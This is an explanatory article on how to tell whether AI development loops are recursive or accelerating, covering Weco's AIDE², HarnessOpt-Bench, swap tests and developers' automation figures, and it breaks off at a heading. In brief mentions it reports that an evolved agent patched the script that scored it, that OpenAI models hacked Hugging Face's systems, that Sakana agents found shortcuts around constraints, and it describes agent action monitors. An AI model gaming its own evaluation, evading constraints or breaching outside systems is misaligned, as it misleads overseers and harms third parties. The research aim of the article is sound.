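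Weco's staff fixed the tasks, budgets, scoring and acceptance rule. They also chose the models and kept them fixed, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one. The outer agent was fixed too. Throughout the main run, Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human engineering, did all the rewriting, even as the research agent it was rewriting improved.

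Srikanth and colleagues describe a system that "proposes changes to its own code", but in the main run, one agent rewrites another, which is outer in form. The word "own" has some basis because the two agents share most of their design, but the improver itself didn't change during the run.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production agent on the same tasks. The loop accepted two rewrites in a second run and four in a third.

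The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and included the full history of its attempts in its prompts. The final agent, AIDE₈₅ (named for the step that produced it), chooses among five strategies using a bandit rule, which balances using strategies that have worked against trying those it has tested less. Every five steps, it continues the best solution so far under a different strategy. It also uses a short summary of its history instead of the full record, which made prompts up to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, allowing more attempts within a fixed budget.

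A good engineer might have done these things. Some of the code has no effect. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it over the test runs, it never changed a choice. They say they can't tell which components produce the gains.

### Did it beat the humans?

Weco then compared the agents on four benchmarks it had not used to choose rewrites. Weather forecasting was unlike any of the selection tasks, while the other three tested familiar kinds of work on new problems. Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are one standard error.

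| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | FML-Bench (research code, % improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
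| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The rewritten agents clearly beat the one they started from, but their results against the human-built agent are mixed. AIDE₈₅ is far ahead of the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better there than the stripped-down starting agent, so two years of human work had apparently not helped on that kind of problem. On FML-Bench, where human engineering had helped a lot, the two are level. On MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅'s lead is about the size of the noise, although AIDE₄₇'s is larger. The weather result looks impressive, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent. The paper's wording, "matches or exceeds", is fair, but the rewritten agents beat two years of expert work only on some of the benchmarks.

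Secondary accounts make it harder to see which baseline a gain is measured against. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's article on the July announcement, reports improvements of 0.053 and 0.042 on MLE-Bench with very small *p*-values. Those figures are close to the September gaps between the evolved agents and the starting agent, 0.052 and 0.044. The gaps to the human-built agent are smaller, at 0.022 and 0.014. The baseline matters because a self-improving system that starts from something bare will nearly always beat its starting point. A more informative test is whether it beats what competent people would have built.

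### Equal budgets and frozen parts

Every agent in a given comparison worked under the same limits, for example $5 per run on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench, so no agent could raise its score simply by spending more on each attempt. These limits don't account for the cost of the search. To find AIDE₈₅, Weco had to run about a hundred candidate agents through the whole set of tasks, and Srikanth and colleagues don't report the total cost.

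The total matters for one of Weco's claims. In July the company proposed a ladder of self-improvement and said AIDE² had reached the first level, "net positive". According to iCompaas, a vendor's website that quotes the definition, a system at this level improves itself "more efficiently than humans improving the same system by hand". Comparing eight days with two years doesn't establish this, because the agent doing the rewriting was itself the product of those two years, so the human work is on both sides of the comparison. Without the cost of each, you can't tell which was more efficient.

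A judge should also ask for a list of everything the system could not change, and check that the list is correct. In AIDE², one of the scoring scripts had a bug that made it crash on all test cases if a single one failed. AIDE₈₅ contains a patch that stops this. The researchers present the patch as the agent repairing a fault it might have exploited, and it does seem benign. But the rewritten agent could therefore affect how its own work was scored, and part of the rise in its grade may come from the patch. The four outside benchmarks don't have this problem, which is a good reason to give them more weight than the climb from 0.703 to 0.778.

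Hidden data matters for the same reason. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² tested and rejected had scored higher than the current best agent on the signal visible to the research agents, but lower on the hidden one. A loop that selected rewrites using only the visible signal would have kept them.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, turn these precautions into a standard test of how well an AI system improves another agent's scaffold. The system under test, called the optimizer, receives a simple working agent (or, for one of the four tasks, a non-working stub) and a limited number of trial runs. It sees detailed results on one set of cases and only an average score on a second. When it has chosen its final version, a separate server scores that version on a third set, which the optimizer has no way to reach. The underlying model, the environment and the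 scoring code are all out of its reach too. The result is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

*g* = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

On OfficeQA, a document question-answering task, the starting agent scored 0.341. The best optimizer, Claude Opus 5, achieved a gain of 0.63, which corresponds to a score of about 0.76. The weakest, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no measurable difference on two of the other tasks. In most runs, the final version's score on the hidden cases was lower than the best score the optimizer had seen while working. Overfitting or a difference between the two sets of cases could explain the drop, but either way the visible score overstated the agent's performance.

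According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), self-improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. Researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs have developed a method meant to overcome this limit. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe it, the test and the agent evolve together, with the test held fixed for a period at a time. Because the test changes, measuring the system's overall progress requires another test that the system never touches.

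### Why a rising score doesn't show recursion

All these precautions establish that the final agent is better at its tasks, but not that the run was recursive.

The graph of a run like AIDE²'s plots the best grade so far, and a new version replaces the old one only when its grade is higher, so the line can never go down. An improver that stayed as good as it was at the start would still produce a line that rises in steps, and so would one that made random edits, given enough tries. In the main run of AIDE², the improver did stay the same, so none of the seven steps can be due to a better improver.

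Results from agents that edit themselves are harder to interpret. As the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark score rises from 20 to 50 percent, the later edits do come from agents that are better at programming. But an edit that made the agent try each bug three times and keep the best attempt would raise the score even if it made the agent no better at finding flaws in its own design. It would also make every test take more compute. Coding and self-editing require some of the same skills, so there is reason to expect some recursion, but researchers still have to measure it.

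### The swap test

The direct way to measure it is to put the improved system in the improver's role and see whether the next round goes better. Let *G*(*i*, *a*) be the grade of the best agent that improver *i* produces when it starts from agent *a* and has a fixed budget. The swap test asks whether

*G*(new improver, *a*) > *G*(old improver, *a*).

Both improvers start from the same agent *a* and have the same models, tasks and money. If the new improver improves *a* more than the old one does, the earlier changes made it better at improving. Each improver needs several runs, since a single run can do well by chance.

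Weco ran a test of this kind and called it the "ignition test". In one arm, AIDE₄₇ rewrote its own code. In the other, the production agent rewrote AIDE₄₇'s code. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ doing the rewriting and 0.782 with the production agent. AIDE₄₇'s average neared its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied too much to draw a firm conclusion from this difference. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

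So the secondary accounts are right that Weco did not show the improved agent to be a better improver, but that doesn't mean Weco ruled it out. iCompaas quotes a July statement from the company that "AIDE47 is not asymptotically better", which sounds firmer than three runs per side can support.

Another problem is that the test compares AIDE₄₇ only with the production agent. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to promote AIDE₄₇ to the outer loop, but it doesn't show whether the rewriting made AIDE₄₇ a better improver. Showing that would take a comparison with AIDE₀, the version from before the rewriting, which the experiment didn't include. AIDE₀ might have done much worse, in which case the run did improve an improver, but only to the level of a good human-built one. Luo and colleagues require this kind of comparison for recursion, between an improver and the same improver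 without what it has gained.

Hyperagents offer the better evidence that an improver can improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues developed hyperagents on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, then moved them to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred hyperagents were good at producing better graders. When the researchers separated the hyperagents' two halves, nearly all the benefit came from the half that makes modifications. This is close to a swap test, with the advantage that knowledge of the old tasks couldn't help much with the new one. The researchers also report that gains from one setting added to gains in another.

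The two results are compatible. The hyperagents started with a very plain improver, and memory and performance tracking are among the first things an engineer would add. AIDE₄₇ was compared with an improver that people had refined for two years. It looks fairly easy for a system to improve on a bare improver, but nobody has yet shown a system overtaking a good one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results, obtained with frozen models and fixed tests, do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

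HarnessOpt-Bench could make swap tests more comparable, since any system that keeps to the budget can enter as the optimizer. Weco could enter AIDE₀, AIDE₄₇ and its production agent and compare their gains. The benchmark already limits the resources used for trial runs, but for this comparison it would also need to limit those used for the optimizer's own reasoning.

Its existing results also suggest where an improver's ability comes from. With the task held constant, changing the optimizer's model moved the gain by 0.142 on average, while changing its scaffold moved it by 0.079. Over five successive GPT releases, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49. An agent with frozen weights can change only its scaffold, which had the smaller effect in these results. The model changes when a developer trains a new one, which is part of the outer loop. However, the scaffolds compared were general-purpose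 products, and one that had evolved for this job might matter more.

### Does the system understand what it is changing?

None of the code-editing agents changed the algorithm that does most of their reasoning, because it is in the frozen weights. The weight-level methods do change it, but through training rather than through a system's understanding of itself, which Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 and Lermen finds missing from present systems.

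Zhang, Yuan and Zhang give a more formal version of Lermen's objection. They begin with the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in the 1940s that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build ones at least as complex as themselves. A machine that reproduces itself needs both working machinery and a description of that machinery. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which they call introspection. To reach it, a system must be able to simulate its own operation and use the simulation to choose changes.

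Their proof that such programs can exist rests on Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure *g* that takes a program and an input, there is a program *e* such that

*e*(*x*) = *g*(*e*, *x*) for every input *x*.

A program can treat its own complete code as data, so it can run a copy of itself inside itself, alter the copy and see what happens. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that their construction is equivalent to the Gödel machine in a specific technical sense.

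They review experiments on current language models and conclude that the models show only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor their own performance to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own structure or the authority to change it. Possible obstacles are that a model doesn't see its own weights when it answers a question, that information flows through its layers in one direction, and that it does only a limited amount of computation in each pass.

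The theorem shows that self-simulating programs exist. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge, it doesn't establish the claim about current models, which rests on their assessment of today's architectures. They propose introspection as a candidate requirement for complete and autonomous self-improvement, so a system below the threshold may still be able to improve itself. The agents described above do so with much less introspection. Their scaffolds are ordinary code that they can read in full, so lack of self-access is hardly a problem for that part of the system.

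Optimizers don't seem to need much diagnosis. In HarnessOpt-Bench, those that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, and optimizers requested the detailed traces in only 7 of the 111 runs. On all four tasks, optimizers that tried changes to more parts of the scaffold tended to gain more. This looks more like trial and error than self-understanding, though these are correlations over a small number of systems.

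Ursekar and colleagues point out that when testing is cheap, you can try many candidates without thinking hard about any of them, but when it's expensive, you have to reason from what you already know. A change to a scaffold costs a few dollars to test. A change to the architecture of a frontier model may take a large training run, and nobody can afford a hundred of those to find seven changes worth keeping. So insight matters most for the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, where the evidence for it is also weakest.

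To test for that insight directly, researchers could ask a model to predict what a specific change to its own weights will do before anyone makes the change. They could then ask the same question of an equally capable model that can study the first only from the outside. If the first model predicted no better than the second, it would have no special knowledge of itself to use.

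## Signs that a developer is running a structured outer loop

Researchers can test a self-modifying agent by running it before and after the change. An outer loop is harder to test because it spans a whole company, including its staff, chips, code and several models. Anyone judging a claim about one has to look for traces the work leaves.

Nearly every leading developer now has an outer loop in a loose sense, since its engineers use current models to write code for later ones. A structured outer loop is a standing process in which the developer gives agents tasks and budgets, uses a test to select which results to keep, and routinely feeds those results back into research. Under ordinary tool use, each engineer decides when to ask a model for help and what to do with the answer. When a better model arrives, a developer with a structured loop can put it to work on every waiting task at once,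 while one that relies on ordinary tool use has to wait for its staff to find out what the new model is good for.

Weco's AIDE² experiment had most of this structure on a small scale, but in the main run the improved agent didn't take over the rewriting.

### One development cycle

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research and development into proposing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They define AI R&D automation as the use of AI for any of this work. In a complete cycle, someone also has to choose the question, train the new model, approve it and use it in the next cycle. Most of the traces below are inferred from what a standing process would need.

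Suppose a company's current model tends to forget early instructions during long tasks, and the company commits staff and chips to fixing this in the next model. In a structured loop, the problem would go into a queue from which agents take their work, and the company could look up who added it. The queue is a sign of structure even if people write every entry. To judge loop closure, the relevant sign is the share of entries that agents write.

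The next step is to propose fixes for the problem, such as adding longer practice tasks or changing how the model handles earlier text. A structured loop would record every idea and its result, so that later agents know what has already failed. An engineer with a chatbot might instead ask for ten suggestions, try one and forget the rest. Models have some ability at this step. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

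The agents then write the code for the experiment, and an agent is listed as the author of a change to the company's training code. Such changes are easy to count, but they don't by themselves show that the company is running a structured outer loop, because an agent is also listed as the author when an engineer asks it to make the same change.

Running the experiment takes chips. Under ordinary tool use, a researcher starts the job and it counts against her team's chip allowance. An agent that works through a queue overnight needs permission to start jobs itself and a limit on how much chip time it may use, and somebody has to set both in advance. That permission and limit are better evidence of a structured outer loop than the code is, because companies allocate chips deliberately.

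A fix that works on a small model still has to be included in the large model's training. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, requires dedicated hardware and months of planning. A structured loop would therefore have deadlines for agents' results and a record linking each item in the training recipe to the experiment behind it. Without such links, the agents may be doing good research that is never used to train a successor.

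A company running a structured loop would also evaluate the fix with a test whose threshold it had set beforehand, and would accumulate a long list of rejected changes. AIDE², for example, accepted seven of 99 proposals. Ordinary teams also drop ideas that don't work, but they seldom count them. A developer that can't give an acceptance rate for its agents' proposals probably has no such test.

Then a person or a program approves the change. Here the company would keep a log of human interventions, recording who stopped or redirected an agent, at what point and why. If people make *D* decisions while the agents complete *N* experiments, the number of human decisions per experiment is

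*d* = *D* / *N*.

A falling *d* suggests that the loop is closing, but *d* can fall even while people make more decisions. If people make 40 decisions over 10 experiments one year and 400 decisions over 1,000 experiments the next, *d* falls from 4 to 0.4. Agents could also lower *d* by splitting one large experiment into twenty trivial ones, so a fair comparison needs experiments of similar size.

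Finally, in a structured loop, the new model would replace the old one in the agents that run the queue, probably before customers get it, since any delay slows the research. Internal deployment alone doesn't prove that this has happened, because a company may give its engineers a new model months before release to use as an assistant, which is ordinary tool use.

### Which signs separate a loop from tool use

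The table ranks the signs by how rare you would expect them to be at a company whose staff merely use AI tools heavily. The ranking is an inference. Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure automation in general and don't order them by this criterion.

| Sign, strongest first | Would ordinary tool use leave it too? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed test promotes or rejects agents' changes, and the next model's training includes those that pass | Hardly ever | Inference, modelled on AIDE² and AlphaEvolve |
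| Agents have their own compute budgets and permission to start jobs | Rarely | Chan and colleagues propose tracking compute and permissions; reading them as signs of structure is inference |
| A new model takes over the research agents' work before its release | Partly, since staff also get early access | Reports on Anthropic describe early internal use; the takeover is inference |
| The company logs human interventions by task | Partly, since a company can log coding sessions too | Anthropic publishes figures of this kind |
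| People make fewer decisions per experiment | Often, since a better assistant needs less guidance | Inference, close to two of Chan and colleagues' metrics |
| Agents are the authors of changes in the training code | Yes | Companies report this for their code in general |

The promotion test comes first because it combines a decision in advance about what counts as better with a way for improvements to get into the successor, and tool use requires neither. Either alone is weaker evidence. If a company ran thousands of agents against a fixed score but only published the results as papers, it would be automating research without running a loop.

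Some of the signs in the lower rows better measure how far humans have withdrawn. A company could have every sign in the first four rows and still have a person approve each change. A lone researcher who lets an agent run for a week makes very few decisions per experiment, even though she has no standing process.

### Metrics that correspond to the signs

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Some need experiments or staff surveys, and others draw on a company's operational and organisational records. Several concern oversight, such as how often a company would catch an agent instructed to sabotage its research.

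The distribution of compute is the closest match to agent budgets. A company would report how much compute goes to uses such as pre-training, experiments, internal inference (running models for its own work) and external deployment (running them for customers). If the company is just growing, internal and external use should rise together. If internal use rises faster, more of the research is probably automated. The measure doesn't distinguish agents working through a queue from engineers who leave an assistant running, so you would also want to know who started the jobs. Market conditions, such as a fall in customer demand, can also shift the balance.

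Permission lists would help with that. The company would use them to state how much human review an AI system needs for actions such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model. A rule that agents may start experiments up to a certain size without asking would be good evidence of a standing process. Chan and colleagues warn that practice may not match the rules, because exceptions may be easy to get and human approval may be perfunctory.

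Two of the metrics concern human decisions. In one, staff answer a survey whenever the company makes a major decision, such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams. They report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The other uses software to record how researchers divide their time between writing code, designing experiments, directing AI tools and checking their output. Chan and colleagues consider a shift towards directing and checking strong evidence of automation, but it would also occur under ordinary tool use. In a mature structured loop, the time spent directing should fall again, because the agents get their tasks from the queue.

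For the approval step, a company would randomly sample AI-generated code changes, analyses and training logs, and record what review each had received and what defects people found later. This is hard when people and AI have written different parts of the same output, so the company may need labels showing which parts came from AI. The labels could also let it trace a change from the agent that wrote it to the model trained on it.

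Other metrics use data that accountants and personnel departments already have. The capital share of AI research spending is

compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100.

The capital share of a developer's spending should rise if AI takes over work from people, but it can also rise when the developer buys more compute. A company that spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on everything else has a capital share of 80 percent. If it then buys a training run for another $100 million, the share rises to 90 percent with no change in who does the research. Headcount is also hard to interpret. It could fall as AI replaces researchers, or stay high or even rise because AI assistance makes each researcher more valuable until the last human tasks are automated.

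The proposal also includes AI systems' scores on tests of research work, and the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The test scores indicate what a loop could do. A successful loop should cause the fall in compute, but better data and larger training runs could cause it too. Staff estimates of their own productivity concern uplift, meaning how much AI assistance speeds up AI development.

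None of the 14 metrics directly covers the promotion test or how an accepted change gets into the next model. Even if a company published all 14, an outsider would still have to infer whether the loop was structured.

Chan and colleagues also rate how sensitive each metric is. They rate test scores and staff surveys as low, partly because companies can use good results for marketing and recruitment. They rate permission lists as moderate to high, and compute distribution and AI's part in major decisions as high. So companies have most reason to withhold the information that would best distinguish a loop from tool use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a collective action problem, since no developer wants to be the only one to report. It recommends that developers agree on standard internal measures, because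 outsiders working from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

### Anthropic: code, reviews and experiments

Anthropic's figures cover several steps of the cycle. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It calls this figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. Its leaders' estimate of 90 percent or more also includes scripts and experimental code.

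The 80 percent figure covers only the step of writing code, and it doesn't measure that step very well. Production code can include code for the company's products, and the figure leaves out the scripts and experimental code where researchers often try out ideas. A company could reach 80 percent through ordinary tool use alone, and the figure doesn't show how much of the training code Claude wrote, whether an agent or an engineer started the work, or whether any of it reached a new model.

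Anthropic also says that an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Because the reviewer is a standing part of the process, it is better evidence of a structured loop than the code share is. But a change can be free of defects without making the next model better. People still review code too, and Anthropic says their review has become a bottleneck.

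The company reports that its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than a year earlier. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months before. A session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that Claude clearly completed the user's task without needing corrections. These figures cover interventions within a task, but not decisions between tasks, such as which one to start and which results to believe.

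Anthropic tests how well each new model runs experiments by giving it the same task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-times speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

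The speed-up test differs from the fixed test at the top of the table because the company uses it to grade a model, not to decide whether to adopt a proposed change to the next model's training. It shows that Claude can carry out an experimental loop once people have set the goal. It doesn't show how often Claude does such work on real training code or what happens to the results.

Anthropic tested Claude's ability to propose ideas more indirectly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models'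 suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Each test covers a single decision in the middle of an investigation, so the results don't show that Claude can choose what to investigate. No agent was steering research while Anthropic collected the data.

In Anthropic's account, a safety project from April 2026 most resembles a structured loop. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Their score was the share they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week, while the agents recovered 97 percent using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute.

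The project had an assigned task, a known cost and a fixed score, and it covered every step from proposing ideas to analysing results. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the project lacked a route back into them. It was one structured project, and Anthropic's account doesn't establish how much of the company's research works this way.

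### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which covers its AI research and development as a whole. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0, AI takes no part in the work. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", working from a high-level prompt under supervision. At AL5, it works with no human in the loop, from identifying the problem to deploying the solution.

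Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, which includes the 26 percent it led. It hadn't reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives collaboration as a separate figure of about 90 percent, so the overlap is easy to miss.

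Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A model may rate a task as led by Claude just because a colleague wrote a grateful message about Claude. If different models rated the work from February and August, that change could also produce part of the rise.

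The rise may also make the models' improvement look more sudden than it was. Work counts towards the 26 percent only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were near the top of AL3 in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved many of them to AL4 by August.

The index in principle covers the cycle from proposing ideas to evaluating results, but a single percentage doesn't show which steps Claude leads. Claude might lead mostly coding, or it might also lead a good deal of experiment design. The scale doesn't measure structure either. An engineer who types a broad request and keeps an eye on the result has produced AL4 work through ordinary tool use.

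Whether a developer has passed a threshold based on such percentages depends heavily on how automation is defined. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers should revise their assumptions about slow AI progress if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. In August, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold if "substantially automate" means AL4, but already well past it if AL3 is enough.

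Other figures from the same disclosure are more useful for judging structure. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. Of the more than one billion agent decisions the company analysed that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or somewhat over 20,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most serious.

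A structured loop would need something like a shared platform with central monitoring. But the monitor is designed to stop harmful actions, so its records don't show how often people redirected the research. An engineer's coding assistant could also count as one of the 30,000 agents. These figures don't show who assigned the agents their tasks or what happened to the results.

Anthropic also reported that in one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI R&D and about 12 percent of its compute for AI-driven AI R&D. To calculate the second percentage, the company must have had some way of separating the compute used for AI-driven research from the rest. AI-driven research's share of all research compute would be close to the second-strongest sign in the table, but it can't be calculated from these two percentages.

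### The November update on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside assessment based on internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control of the process. Much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

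The models behind this work were unreleased. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training runs finished between July and October. This confirms that Anthropic uses new models for research before releasing them to customers. It doesn't show that each model automatically took over a queue of tasks from the previous one, and the description of a research assistant suggests that staff directed much of the work.

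ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. By his summary, one of them is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. So people still appear to supply the most valuable ideas or decisions in training, the step that matters most for a successor. McCandlish also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

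Anthropic in October 2026 therefore seems to use tools extremely heavily and to have several parts of a structured loop: a shared agent platform, automated code review and early internal deployment. Evidence for the strongest signs is missing, possibly only because it is confidential. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

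### OpenAI, Google and Sakana AI

OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

The definition covers the middle of the cycle: writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. It explicitly leaves the choice of question to people, and it doesn't cover how a result gets into the training of the next model or who approves it. An intern in this sense could work within a structured loop or for whichever researcher needs help that day.

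In September 2026, the technology news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. An intervention log would provide this kind of figure, which is more informative than the label "intern". The figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed despite human intervention. It could also count one short correction the same as a complete change of plan.

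OpenAI's safety rules similarly treat AI as a helper. Chan and colleagues note that the rules set the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model with the same impact as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company could cross that threshold without running a structured loop.

Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. The pause is direct evidence that people could still stop the cycle at the training step, but it doesn't show how often they intervene when nothing has gone wrong.

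Chan and colleagues cite an earnings call by Alphabet, Google's parent company, for the figure that AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google. The figure measures only the code-writing step, and it covers the whole company, where many engineers work on search, advertising and other products unrelated to training models. Comparing it with Anthropic's 80 percent doesn't show which company has automated more of its AI research, because Anthropic counts merged lines and is a much more specialised business.

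AlphaEvolve is better evidence of a structured outer loop at Google, even though it cut training time by only 1 percent. Google used a change that had passed its test to train Gemini, so the strongest sign in the table is present in at least one case. To call this a standing process, you would need to know how many such changes Google has adopted since, and whether it routinely uses each new Gemini model in AlphaEvolve.

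Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has declared a programme of this kind, and in 2026 it set up an RSI Lab to redesign AI development with AI. Its plan begins with models built to act as agents. These would power an "AI Scientist" that runs research from start to finish and then builds better agent models. This cycle is an outer loop. In a later phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of their own architectures. That phase could be an inner or outer loop, depending on whether the running system or a successor gets the new architecture.

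Sakana has some earlier results on individual steps. In 2024, a language model proposed and wrote DiscoPOP, a new algorithm for training models on preferences between answers, through repeated rounds of selection. In 2025, another system, ShinkaEvolve, produced a new formula for spreading work evenly across the specialised parts of a large model. Both projects covered proposing, coding and testing a change to the training process. Sakana also lists failures it has seen, including self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

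Sakana's announcement describes a complete loop, including the route back that is hard to find in the larger companies' figures. But it is a plan, and it contains no agent budgets, acceptance rates or intervention counts from a running cycle. To show that the loop exists, Sakana would have to identify a model whose training includes a change produced by its AI Scientist, and show that the same model powers the AI Scientist's next round.

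## Measuring whether the loop speeds up AI development

A developer could run the full cycle that Sakana describes, with each new model powering the next round of research, and still not develop AI any faster. The agents might be doing work that was never holding anyone up. Claims about speed tend to mix up three quantities:

- **Share of the work:** how much of AI development AI systems do.
- **Overall speed-up, or uplift:** how much faster the whole process goes than it would with the same staff and compute but no AI.
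- **Growth of the speed-up:** whether uplift rises from one model generation to the next.

AI may write nearly all the code and still speed up development only slightly, because most of the time is spent waiting for experiments to finish. A large speed-up can also stay constant from one model to the next. If this year's model makes development twice as fast as it would be without AI, and next year's model does the same, the company's pace doubles once and then stays at that level. Only a speed-up that grows with each generation, such as from 2 to 2.5 to 3.2 times, shows that gains compound.

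### From a share of the work to an overall speed-up

Suppose that a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Under Amdahl's law, the part of the work that AI does not speed up limits the overall speed-up. If AI makes 80 percent of the work 10 times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so the overall speed-up is about 3.6 times. In Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026. If AI did that share in no time, the overall speed-up would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times.

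| Share of working time that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

The ceiling in the last column rises slowly at first and then steeply. A small speed-up today could therefore become large once people have only a few tasks left.

The formula assumes that *p* is a share of working time, measured before AI took over the work. Anthropic's index may not measure this, because it doesn't necessarily weight the tasks Claude leads by the hours people would have spent on them, and some of those tasks might not have existed without AI. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The company says this work wouldn't have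 happened otherwise. Counting such work raises AI's share without shortening any job that people were already doing. The ceiling of 1.35 also leaves out tasks on which Claude collaborates but doesn't lead, and those may go faster too.

Even with the right *p*, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the speedup. It assumes that tasks are done one after another. If two tasks run side by side, speeding up the one that would have finished first saves no time. The formula also assumes that the job stays the same. A company may gain more than the formula predicts if it moves people from the accelerated tasks to the slow ones, or replaces one carefully planned experiment with twenty cheap ones.

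### A test that could show growth

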